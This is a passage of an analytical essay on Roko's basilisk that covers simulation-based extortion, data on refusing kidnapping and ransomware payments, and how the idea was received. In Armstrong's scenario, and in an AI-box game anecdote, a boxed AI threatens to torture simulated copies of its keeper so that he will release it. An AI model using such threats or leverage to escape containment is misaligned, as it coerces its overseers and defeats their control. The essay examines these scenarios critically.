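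Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists because the Force never lies, but the donor has no such assurance that copies of her exist. Making them would be another way for a future agent to spend resources on carrying out its threat, so an agent that wouldn't punish a refusal has no reason to make them.

In Stuart Armstrong's version, which Slate Star Codex calls "simulation capture", the AI system already exists and is locked in a box. It tells its keeper that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, that they are all now hearing the same words, and that it will torture them if they refuse to let it out. If this is true, the keeper is almost certainly a copy, but he can't check, and the system would gain just as much by lying. To copy him, the system would also have to know him so well that it could predict whether he would switch it off instead of giving in.

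Slate Star Codex also raises the stranger possibility that two copies of one consciousness cannot exist, and that a single consciousness instead spreads across all the places where it is running. The system could then make its copies slightly different from the original and take 99.9999% of the original's consciousness with them. A commenter objected that creating a replica on the moon would instantly halve a person's consciousness on Earth, which seems to allow signals faster than light. Armstrong's threat doesn't need this idea, since it would be enough for the keeper to doubt whether he is the original or a copy.

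Elga was uneasy about his own conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, in the same mental state as his, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. When he read the message, he should then conclude that he was probably one of those brains and hold out. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and he with millions. The donor also faces conflicting demands, and she doesn't know who would make the most copies of her or what they would want.

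### A version without a bargain

A forum post called *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* gives a version of the argument meant to work without any acausal deal. In it, you face the question "Should you do everything you can to create an observer who faces this same question and will suffer horribly for answering no?" If you answer no, you might be an observer created by someone who answered yes.

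The post compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the world is ordinary and one person in 10,000 ever considers this question. Under the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers considering it. If you reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers, the fact that you are considering the question favors the second hypothesis by 10,000 to 1.

The probability of being in a simulation depends on both that ratio and how likely the second world was to begin with. If the second world's initial probability was one in a billion, it rises to only about one in 100,000. To reach the 10% that would justify complying in the extortion game, it would have to start at about one in 90,000. A world full of observers who suffer for answering yes would get the same boost.

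The post admits that this reasoning favors any world in which most observers share your exact thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism. It also considers another way of counting, in which each world contains exactly one observer who is you, so your thought doesn't favor either world. Elga's principle can't settle the matter because it doesn't compare different possible worlds.

One reader replied that no rational agent would carry out the threat unless it had something to gain. The author answered that an agent might punish people because it feared that it was in a simulation itself and would suffer for being lenient. Another reader thought that such an agent would try to please its simulators and would ignore long-dead humans unless the simulators wanted them punished. In that case, each agent might punish out of fear of the next, and the chain could continue until the end of the universe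 without the fear ever proving justified.

A third suggestion was to threaten the agent in return by committing to create thousands of AI systems that would simulate it and punish it if it tortured anyone. The author pointed out that this would also mean creating observers to punish them. Another reader thought people are too lazy to let such arguments change their behavior. If so, few would ever answer yes, and the simulated world would be unlikely from the start.

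The post is right that its version does not require the target to influence or predict a particular agent. But the simulated world exists only if enough people answer yes, and answering yes means creating victims, which is far worse than giving money away.

Elga assumes that Dr. Evil knows nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so he can trust his memories of Dr. Evil's past even if he is Dup. Someone who suspects that a superintelligence is simulating her can't assume this, so her evidence that a superintelligence will exist and would punish refusal might be part of the simulation.

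### What remains under each view

If the target is alive when the agent arrives, the punishment could reach her on any view of personal identity. The views differ mainly on whether it could reach her after she dies.

| What the target believes | Punishing copies after her death | Being a copy already |
|---|---|---|
| A person survives in a single psychological successor | Could harm her if there is one accurate copy, but not if there are several | Still possible |
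| A person lasts only as long as her body or brain | Harms someone else | Still possible |
| Psychological connection matters, not identity | Matters to her more the more accurate the copies are, however many there are | Still possible |
| Simulated minds feel nothing | Harms nobody unless the agent builds living bodies | Possible only if she is a biological duplicate |

A donor who expects to die before any superintelligence arrives, and who regards copies as other people, therefore has to fear for herself only if she is already a copy awaiting punishment, the case in the last column. She would have a reason to pay only if she put the chance of this above 10%, and she would have to reach that estimate without a message like the one Dr. Evil received.

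## What kidnapping and ransomware show about refusing to pay

If refusing in advance removes the reason to threaten, people known for refusing should receive fewer threats. Kidnapping and ransomware are common enough for researchers to test this prediction.

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. That year, members of the group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed both men a few hours later. The policy binds only the government, so American families and companies can still pay.

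### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) makes the best quantitative case for refusing. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, eight of them also in the EU. The table shows how often kidnappers of each country's citizens won a concession.

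| Hostages' country | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Their statistical model estimates when the underlying rate of kidnapping shifted and how much earlier concessions affected it. They found that kidnappers' successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings for 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more for 1978–2013. They also estimated that by refusing to make concessions, the United States and the United Kingdom had avoided an 87% rise in the rate at which terrorists kidnapped their citizens.

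In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (RAND, 2018), the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins reached a more skeptical conclusion. He counted kidnapping victims in a terrorism database covering 1970 to 2016 and found 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain, the two countries that most clearly refuse to pay, ranked first and second. The number of American victims fell only from 78 in the 1970s to 66 in the 1980s, then rose to 118 in the 1990s. Jenkins warned that it is hard to draw any firm conclusion from an average of about eight Americans a year.

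The think tank New America also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). It counted 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons taken hostage since 2001.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Counts of hostages by nationality can't show the number of Americans that terrorists would have kidnapped if the US government had paid ransoms. The counts also depend on how many people from each country live or travel where kidnappers operate. If three times as many Americans as French citizens worked in a war zone, equal numbers of hostages would mean that each American faced a third of the risk that each French citizen did.

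Brandt and colleagues try to estimate the missing comparison, but their method has its own weakness. A collapsing state makes kidnapping easier and may also make it easier to hold hostages until somebody pays, so concessions and later kidnappings could rise together without one causing the other. Jenkins adds that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Governments also deny paying, so the record of concessions is probably incomplete.

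Jenkins accepts that paying can encourage kidnappers. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the next year and 70 for the Swiss ambassador after that. He considers this kind of evidence stronger than the evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. Paying could encourage them even if refusing doesn't deter them, provided that a ransom is only one of several things they can gain or that somebody else will pay it.

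### Why kidnappers ignore a refusal

Jenkins gives three reasons why a policy of refusal might not deter a kidnapper, which correspond to three conditions for it to work.

**The kidnapper has to know about the policy.** Remote tribal groups and individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and they probably didn't know U.S. policy. A kidnapper who does know the policy must also know whom he is seizing. A 2015 West Point study that Jenkins summarizes found that jihadist groups often seized whoever was available, and that nationality mainly affected what happened to the hostages afterwards.

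**Refusing to pay deters kidnappers only if they believe the refusal.** In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages in Lebanon released. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released some hostages and seized others, which left them with more to trade. Even a government that keeps its promise not to pay has trouble proving it, because some terrorists assume that a rescue or an escape was a disguised deal.

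**Refusing to pay works only if the kidnapper has nothing else to gain.** Jenkins considers other motives the most important reason it fails. Terrorists can use hostages to get publicity, shield themselves from bombing or put pressure on a different government. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that most terrorist kidnappers start with political demands and ask for money later as a "Plan B". ISIS reportedly asked for €100 million for one American hostage, James Foley, which suggests it was not very interested in being paid.

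Argentina came closer to meeting these conditions in the early 1970s. The government refused kidnappers' demands, and urban guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping company executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials while putting people whose employers were willing to pay at greater risk.

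Refusing to pay can also be deadly for people who are kidnapped anyway. In the West Point study, jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Western hostages. Hatred of the United States probably explains part of the difference, but a government that refuses still accepts a greater risk to the current hostage in the hope of preventing later kidnappings.

Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers matters more than any policy on ransoms. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Brazil, which made concessions, in Uruguay, which refused to make them, and in Argentina, where companies paid ransoms. All three governments had crushed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. Arrests may work better than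 killings, or the guerrillas of the 1970s may have been easier to deter.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into computer systems and demand money to unlock files or to keep stolen data private. Most of them want money, so refusing to pay should deter them more than it deters terrorists.

The best official figures come from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) shows that payments reported by financial institutions rose to about $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024, while the number of incidents hardly changed, from 1,512 to 1,476. The fall in payments followed police operations against two large gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit. This drop is weak evidence about refusal, because only 176 of the 7,395 reports from 2022 to 2024 involved a victim that did not pay.

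The 2025 figures come from companies that sell security or investigation services. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives estimates by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50%. Victims paid about $820 million, compared with $892 million in 2024, but Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments.

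Estimates of how many ransomware victims pay vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives Chainalysis's estimate for 2024. ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025) reports figures from Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026) covers a report by the consultancies S-RM and FGS Global, and Sophos (2026) publishes its own survey.

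| Source of estimate | Earlier share paying | Latest share paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 63% (2024) | 28% (2025) |
| Coveware | 28% (early 2024) | 23% (third quarter of 2025) |
| S-RM and FGS Global | 14% (2024) | 24% (2025) |
| Sophos, victims whose data attackers had encrypted | About 50% (four-year average) | 48% (2026 report) |

The companies disagree on whether the share of victims who pay is falling, partly because they count different victims. Sophos's figure leaves out organizations that stopped the attack before losing access to their data, and those organizations have less reason to pay. If Chainalysis's rate depends on the attacks that gangs claim, a gang could lower the rate by exaggerating its list of victims, even if no more victims refused to pay.

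If Chainalysis is right, far more victims refused to pay in 2025, yet gangs attacked more often. Refusing may still have reduced what gangs earned. Total payments were roughly flat while claimed attacks rose by half, so gangs earned about a third less per claimed attack. The drop is slightly larger if the total stays at $820 million. But extortion can remain profitable even when few victims pay. With the payoffs of the extortion game, an attacker gains an average of about 30 per victim if 63% pay and about 10 if 28% pay, and extortion becomes unprofitable only if the share falls below 9%. For real gangs the break-even share may be much lower, since withholding a decryption key takes no effort.

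*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) models how ransomware gangs set their prices and concludes that when fewer people pay, the most profitable ransom to demand falls, and so does the profit. In 2025, however, the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Chainalysis figures reported in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. This may be because the victims who stopped paying were those with the least to lose, so those who still paid were more desperate.

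The same model implies that a gang should return the files of everyone who pays, because victims will pay more if they trust it. Not all gangs do this. FinCEN reports that some asked for more money after the first payment. A victim who expects further demands has less reason to pay, just as the donor would have less reason if she doubted that paying would protect her.

### Laws against paying

A legal ban on payment should be more credible than a promise not to pay, because it takes the decision away from frightened victims. By 2022, North Carolina and Florida had forbidden public bodies to pay ransomware gangs. North Carolina also restricts public bodies from communicating with the attackers, which puts a gang in the position of Schelling's kidnapper who cannot contact the family.

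*An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (The Record, 2022) quotes experts who doubted that the bans would work. Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft argued that gangs had a reason to keep attacking states with bans, because stopping would encourage other states to pass them. A gang that keeps attacking is refusing to adapt to its target's commitment, as in a commitment race. It would bear the expense of its attacks alone but share the benefit with all the other gangs.

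Allan Liska of Recorded Future, which owns The Record, pointed out that a school could hide a ransom in the fee it pays a company to respond to the attack. The gang could then threaten to reveal the illegal payment unless it received more. He also said he was surprised that gangs had not attacked North Carolina more often out of spite. His remark is weak evidence for the ban, since he gave no figures and the law was new.

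Nobody appears to have published a careful evaluation of either ban. Such an evaluation would have to compare attacks on public bodies before and after the law, in states with and without bans, and check whether gangs had switched to attacking private companies. An expert quoted by StateScoop expected them to switch, much as Argentina's guerrillas had. Jenkins reports that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, with little apparent effect.

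The United Kingdom may be a better test. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed banning ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector* (Leiu, 2025) reports that the government confirmed the plan in July. Negotiators quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* expected a ban to discourage some attackers and make others more aggressive. A ban would not affect those who want to steal data or cause disruption for political reasons.

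### What carries over to a future agent

A ransomware gang usually has to attack before it can find out who will pay. Suppose 280 of 1,000 possible victims would pay. Under the payoffs of the extortion game, a gang that attacks everyone gains 50 from each of the 280 payers and loses 5 on each of the 720 refusers, for a net gain of 10,400. If it could identify the payers in advance, it would attack only them and gain 14,000, and the refusers would be safe. So when extortionists know little about their targets, the theory predicts frequent attacks on people who refuse to pay.

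A superintelligence might know much more about the donor than a gang knows about its victims. It could have read what she wrote and observed what she did, and it might predict far better than any gang how people like her respond to threats. It would then meet the conditions of knowing her policy and believing it. If it knew only as much as a gang does, her refusal would give her little protection.

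We can learn less about the agent from the studies of kidnapping, because kidnappers learn from one victim before choosing the next. Brandt and colleagues estimated how success encouraged later attempts. The agent looks back on people who have all made their decisions, so it cannot try a threat on one donor and adjust it for another. A donor also lacks the usual public-spirited reason for refusing, which is that a refusal may teach the extortionist to leave other people alone.

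Terrorists who kidnap someone and get no ransom may still win publicity or recruits. The donor's agent would have no audience to impress or recruit, so it would probably gain less than they do from hurting someone who refuses.

The measure Jenkins found most effective has no direct equivalent against a superintelligence, since no police force could arrest one powerful enough to carry out the threat. People would have to act earlier, by preventing anyone from building an agent that punishes people who refuse.

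## How people have responded to the idea

The agent in Roko's argument gains only if frightened people help to build it. The reactions recorded since 2010 have instead mostly been one person's nightmares, a moderator's anger, years of rumor and a lot of ridicule.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied on 24 July 2010, the day after Roko's post. He began by quoting Roko's remark about the person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares, then called Roko an idiot and wrote part of the comment in capitals. According to LessWrong, he said he banned the post because it might give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic from the forum for about five years.

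The first reason holds even if the argument is worthless, but the second holds only if some version of the argument is right. Yudkowsky did not say which reason mattered more to him, so readers could easily conclude that he thought Roko was right.

In 2014 Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit and called his outburst foolish. He had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought Roko's version was correct, but he feared that some unknown variant might be. He thought nobody gained anything by reading such ideas, so a remote chance of harm was reason enough to delete them. He compared the situation to Langford's story, in which the villains paint the deadly image on walls and the good people try to remove it.

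This account mostly fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, when he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he didn't mention variants or reject Roko's version in that comment, and he later admitted that he should have made his view clear. He also wrote this account after four years of mockery, so he had a reason to present his motives favorably.

### Why the ban drew attention

An information hazard is a risk of harm from people learning something. LessWrong's examples include specifications for dangerous technologies and material that triggers a person's anxiety disorder. Roko's post could have harmed readers by exposing them to a real punisher or just by frightening them, but only harm from fright has been documented.

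Yudkowsky thought experts should never discuss such hazards, even to explain why an idea fails, because someone might then fix the idea's flaws. This rule works badly when the harm is fear, because people who have already read the argument can't choose to forget it, and a good rebuttal would help them. The ban kept rebuttals off the site where they were most likely to look for one.

The ban also made the argument famous. People call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made many more people look at it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone, and that it would have distressed one in 1,000 of them, or two people. If the ban brought the argument to a million people, and only one in 10,000 was distressed because most of them met it as a joke, that would be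 100 people.

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger argues that Yudkowsky handled Roko's post badly whether or not its argument was dangerous. If someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If nobody could, banning discussion of it was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. A reader suspects Yudkowsky wanted the publicity, but Bensinger thinks anger and haste better explain his behavior.

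Another reader objected that people hear about censorship only when it fails. He mentioned a program on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. The basilisk affair is therefore weak evidence about censorship in general, though it is better evidence about the mistake of loudly deleting something many people have already read. LessWrong itself calls the affair an isolated and unusual incident.

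### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor described the episode in RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, writing that Yudkowsky and others were deleting an idea too horrible to know about and adding, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for several years because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss it on their own site.

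In July 2014, David Auerbach called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in Slate. He wrote that it endangered only people who already accepted the theories behind it, and that at least some LessWrong members did. Bensinger complains that the article never addressed how many members did. LessWrong adds that the only evidence of widespread belief in outside accounts was the forum's own moderation, though it grants that the ban made such evidence hard to collect.

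Gwern, a LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure whom it affected when they knew no such people. This is one insider's impression, and LessWrong and Bensinger both had a reputation to defend. Their accounts are also not independent, since Bensinger's post announced the LessWrong article and a reader thanked him for writing it. Still, the people who claimed that belief in the basilisk was common had less evidence.

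| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| One person had terrible nightmares | Roko's report about someone who wished to stay anonymous |
| Yudkowsky banned the topic to protect readers | His own comments in 2010 and 2014 |
| Yudkowsky thought Roko's argument was correct | An inference from the ban, which he denies |
| Many forum members believed the argument | An inference from the ban, which Gwern disputes |
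| People used the argument to raise money | Websites repeated the claim, but Bensinger says none gave an example |

One commenter on Bensinger's post seemed to know who had been so upset, and described a man with extremely strong emotions who tended towards anxiety and obsession. If the commenter was right, the case shows how the argument can affect a vulnerable person, but it is weak evidence of how most readers react.

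Another commenter mentioned a possible case of someone giving in. In the AI-box game, one player pretends to be an AI locked in a box and tries to talk another player, the keeper, into releasing it. As far as he knew, at least one player had succeeded by threatening to simulate and torture the keeper. He gave no source, and the case comes from a game. The threat was also an ordinary one, because the keeper received it in a message before deciding what to do.

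### Jokes and good manners

The idea later became a joke. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video in 2015, and Elon Musk got in touch with her after thinking of the same pun. Publicity for her later song "We Appreciate Power" promised that listening to it would make future AI overlords less likely to delete the listener's offspring.

Some people likewise joke that they say "please" to chatbots in case the machines remember. Even when they mean it, their politeness is weak evidence of whether they would make sacrifices for a future agent. In the extortion game, giving in lowers the target's payoff by 10, so she should do it only if refusing raises her chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. If typing "please" lowers her payoff by 0.001, an increase of more than 1 in 100,000 is enough, a threshold 10,000 times lower. Someone could therefore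 sensibly be polite out of a fear far too weak to justify giving in to extortion.

Surveys of politeness to AI would need careful wording to measure this fear. Many people are polite out of habit or because they think it gets them better answers, and some who gave fear of robot revenge as their reason would be joking. Researchers could ask respondents how likely they think retaliation is and what they would give up to avoid it. A survey about the basilisk itself should ask separately whether people have heard the argument, think it is sound, have been frightened by it and have done anything differently because of it, since people can fear an argument without believing it or believe it without acting on it.

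### A religious idea among atheists

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, a scholarly term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not consider themselves religious. She examines how the argument draws on older religious arguments, how people on the forum reacted, and how they came to expect the singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, as if it were a being with intentions.

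Her sources are mostly texts, including RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, the Slate article, and threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, where users proposed ways to defeat it. She also cites a page about The Game, a prank in which anyone who remembers the game loses. The basilisk is similar in that merely thinking about it is supposed to put a person at risk.

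Singler sees a tension within the community. Its members say they want to perfect human reasoning and openly scorn religion, yet the story that caused them so much anxiety has an all-powerful judge, a punishment for those who knew and did not help, and a way to be spared.

The idea's resemblance to religion helps to explain why it is so easy to remember and pass on. But texts about the basilisk come from people who cared enough to write them, so they can't show how common anxiety about it was. The resemblance also doesn't show that the argument is wrong, because whether the argument succeeds doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever believed in hell.

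### Ziz LaSota

The most serious reported case concerns Ziz LaSota, a blogger involved in the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. Beam (2025) reported in the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I.* that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to expect "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" to torture her for as long as the universe lasted if she kept trying to save the world.

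This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat. His agent was benevolent and punished people for doing too little to reduce existential risk, while LaSota feared hostile systems that would punish her for trying to reduce it. A person who took both threats seriously would expect punishment whatever she did. In her statement, LaSota described being afraid but didn't say that she stopped trying.

Authorities call LaSota the apparent leader of a small group that the press has named the Zizians, although its members don't use the name or accept that they have a leader. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* (2026) reports that the group has links to six deaths since 2022. The dead include a California landlord, the parents of group member Michelle Zajko, U.S. Border Patrol agent David Maland, and two other members of the group.

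Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty in a federal case about illegal possession of guns and ammunition, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026). In November 2026 she won permission to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*). On 24 November, a judge refused to release her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger, according to Andy Ngo, who writes about the group with open hostility.

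Other members face more serious charges. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can't do it, I'll do it’* that her September hearing was the first in more than a year, and that the judge set the next one for 23 November. Ngo also reports that prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 over the killing of her parents.

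Nothing in these reports connects the killings to fear of a future agent, although a Futurism headline called the group a "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult". According to The Independent, radical views about veganism, gender identity and AI drew the members together. Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, offered Beam a broader explanation. She thought that expecting AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody already takes people partway to a doomsday cult. Someone can have that expectation without having heard of the basilisk.

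To show that the basilisk contributed to a crime, prosecutors or reporters would need evidence about a particular decision, such as a message in which a member gave fear of punishment as a reason for acting. LaSota's blog shows that the idea frightened her, but not what that fear led her to do, let alone what it led others to do.

### A picture of the AI industry

By 2026, critics were using the basilisk as evidence about the people who build AI. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), by Albert Burneko, responds to two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, one of whom had resigned, who had warned that AI could kill everyone. Burneko thinks most people in the industry who issue such warnings want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it and stop asking whether they should. In his view, they do not want to stop or slow the work.

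He sees the same trick in the basilisk. It presents an imagined future as settled, and people who adapt to it now stop thinking of the future as something they can choose together. He answers that people can collectively refuse to permit any technology that could exterminate them.

This criticism identifies a real weakness in the selfish version of the argument, which works only on people who expect others to build the agent anyway. But it fits Roko poorly, since he wanted people to avoid building the agent. Burneko's claim about the industry's motives is also hard to test. His main evidence is that most people who issue these warnings keep their jobs, but they might stay because they think AI is inevitable, hope to make it safer or are paid well.

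Other critics use the idea to discredit particular people. A passage that West Coast Stat Views reproduces calls the basilisk an unhinged belief and stresses that it came from the website of Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligence. Yudkowsky rejected the argument and banned it. Bensinger points out that using a bad argument to extort money is a much more serious offense than owning a blog where someone else posted one.

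The association may still have affected the debate about AI. LessWrong suggests that such a strange idea could deter conventional computer scientists from working on controlling advanced AI, while attracting people who enjoy unusual ideas. If the first effect is larger, the basilisk has made a safe superintelligence harder to build, contrary to what Roko's agent would have wanted.

### Frightened by people, not by the agent

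Expecting punishment has clearly affected some people, even though no agent has threatened them. But a future agent has a reason to punish refusers only if its own policy influenced people. In the known cases, people were responding to what other people had said. The person with nightmares was reacting to Roko's argument, and many later readers heard of it only because Yudkowsky had banned it and journalists had written about the ban.

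LaSota feared a coalition of systems that nobody had designed, so their real policies could hardly have shaped her beliefs about them. An agent reading her blog later would learn that a person can fear a future punisher, but it would find no evidence that punishing anyone had ever benefited it.
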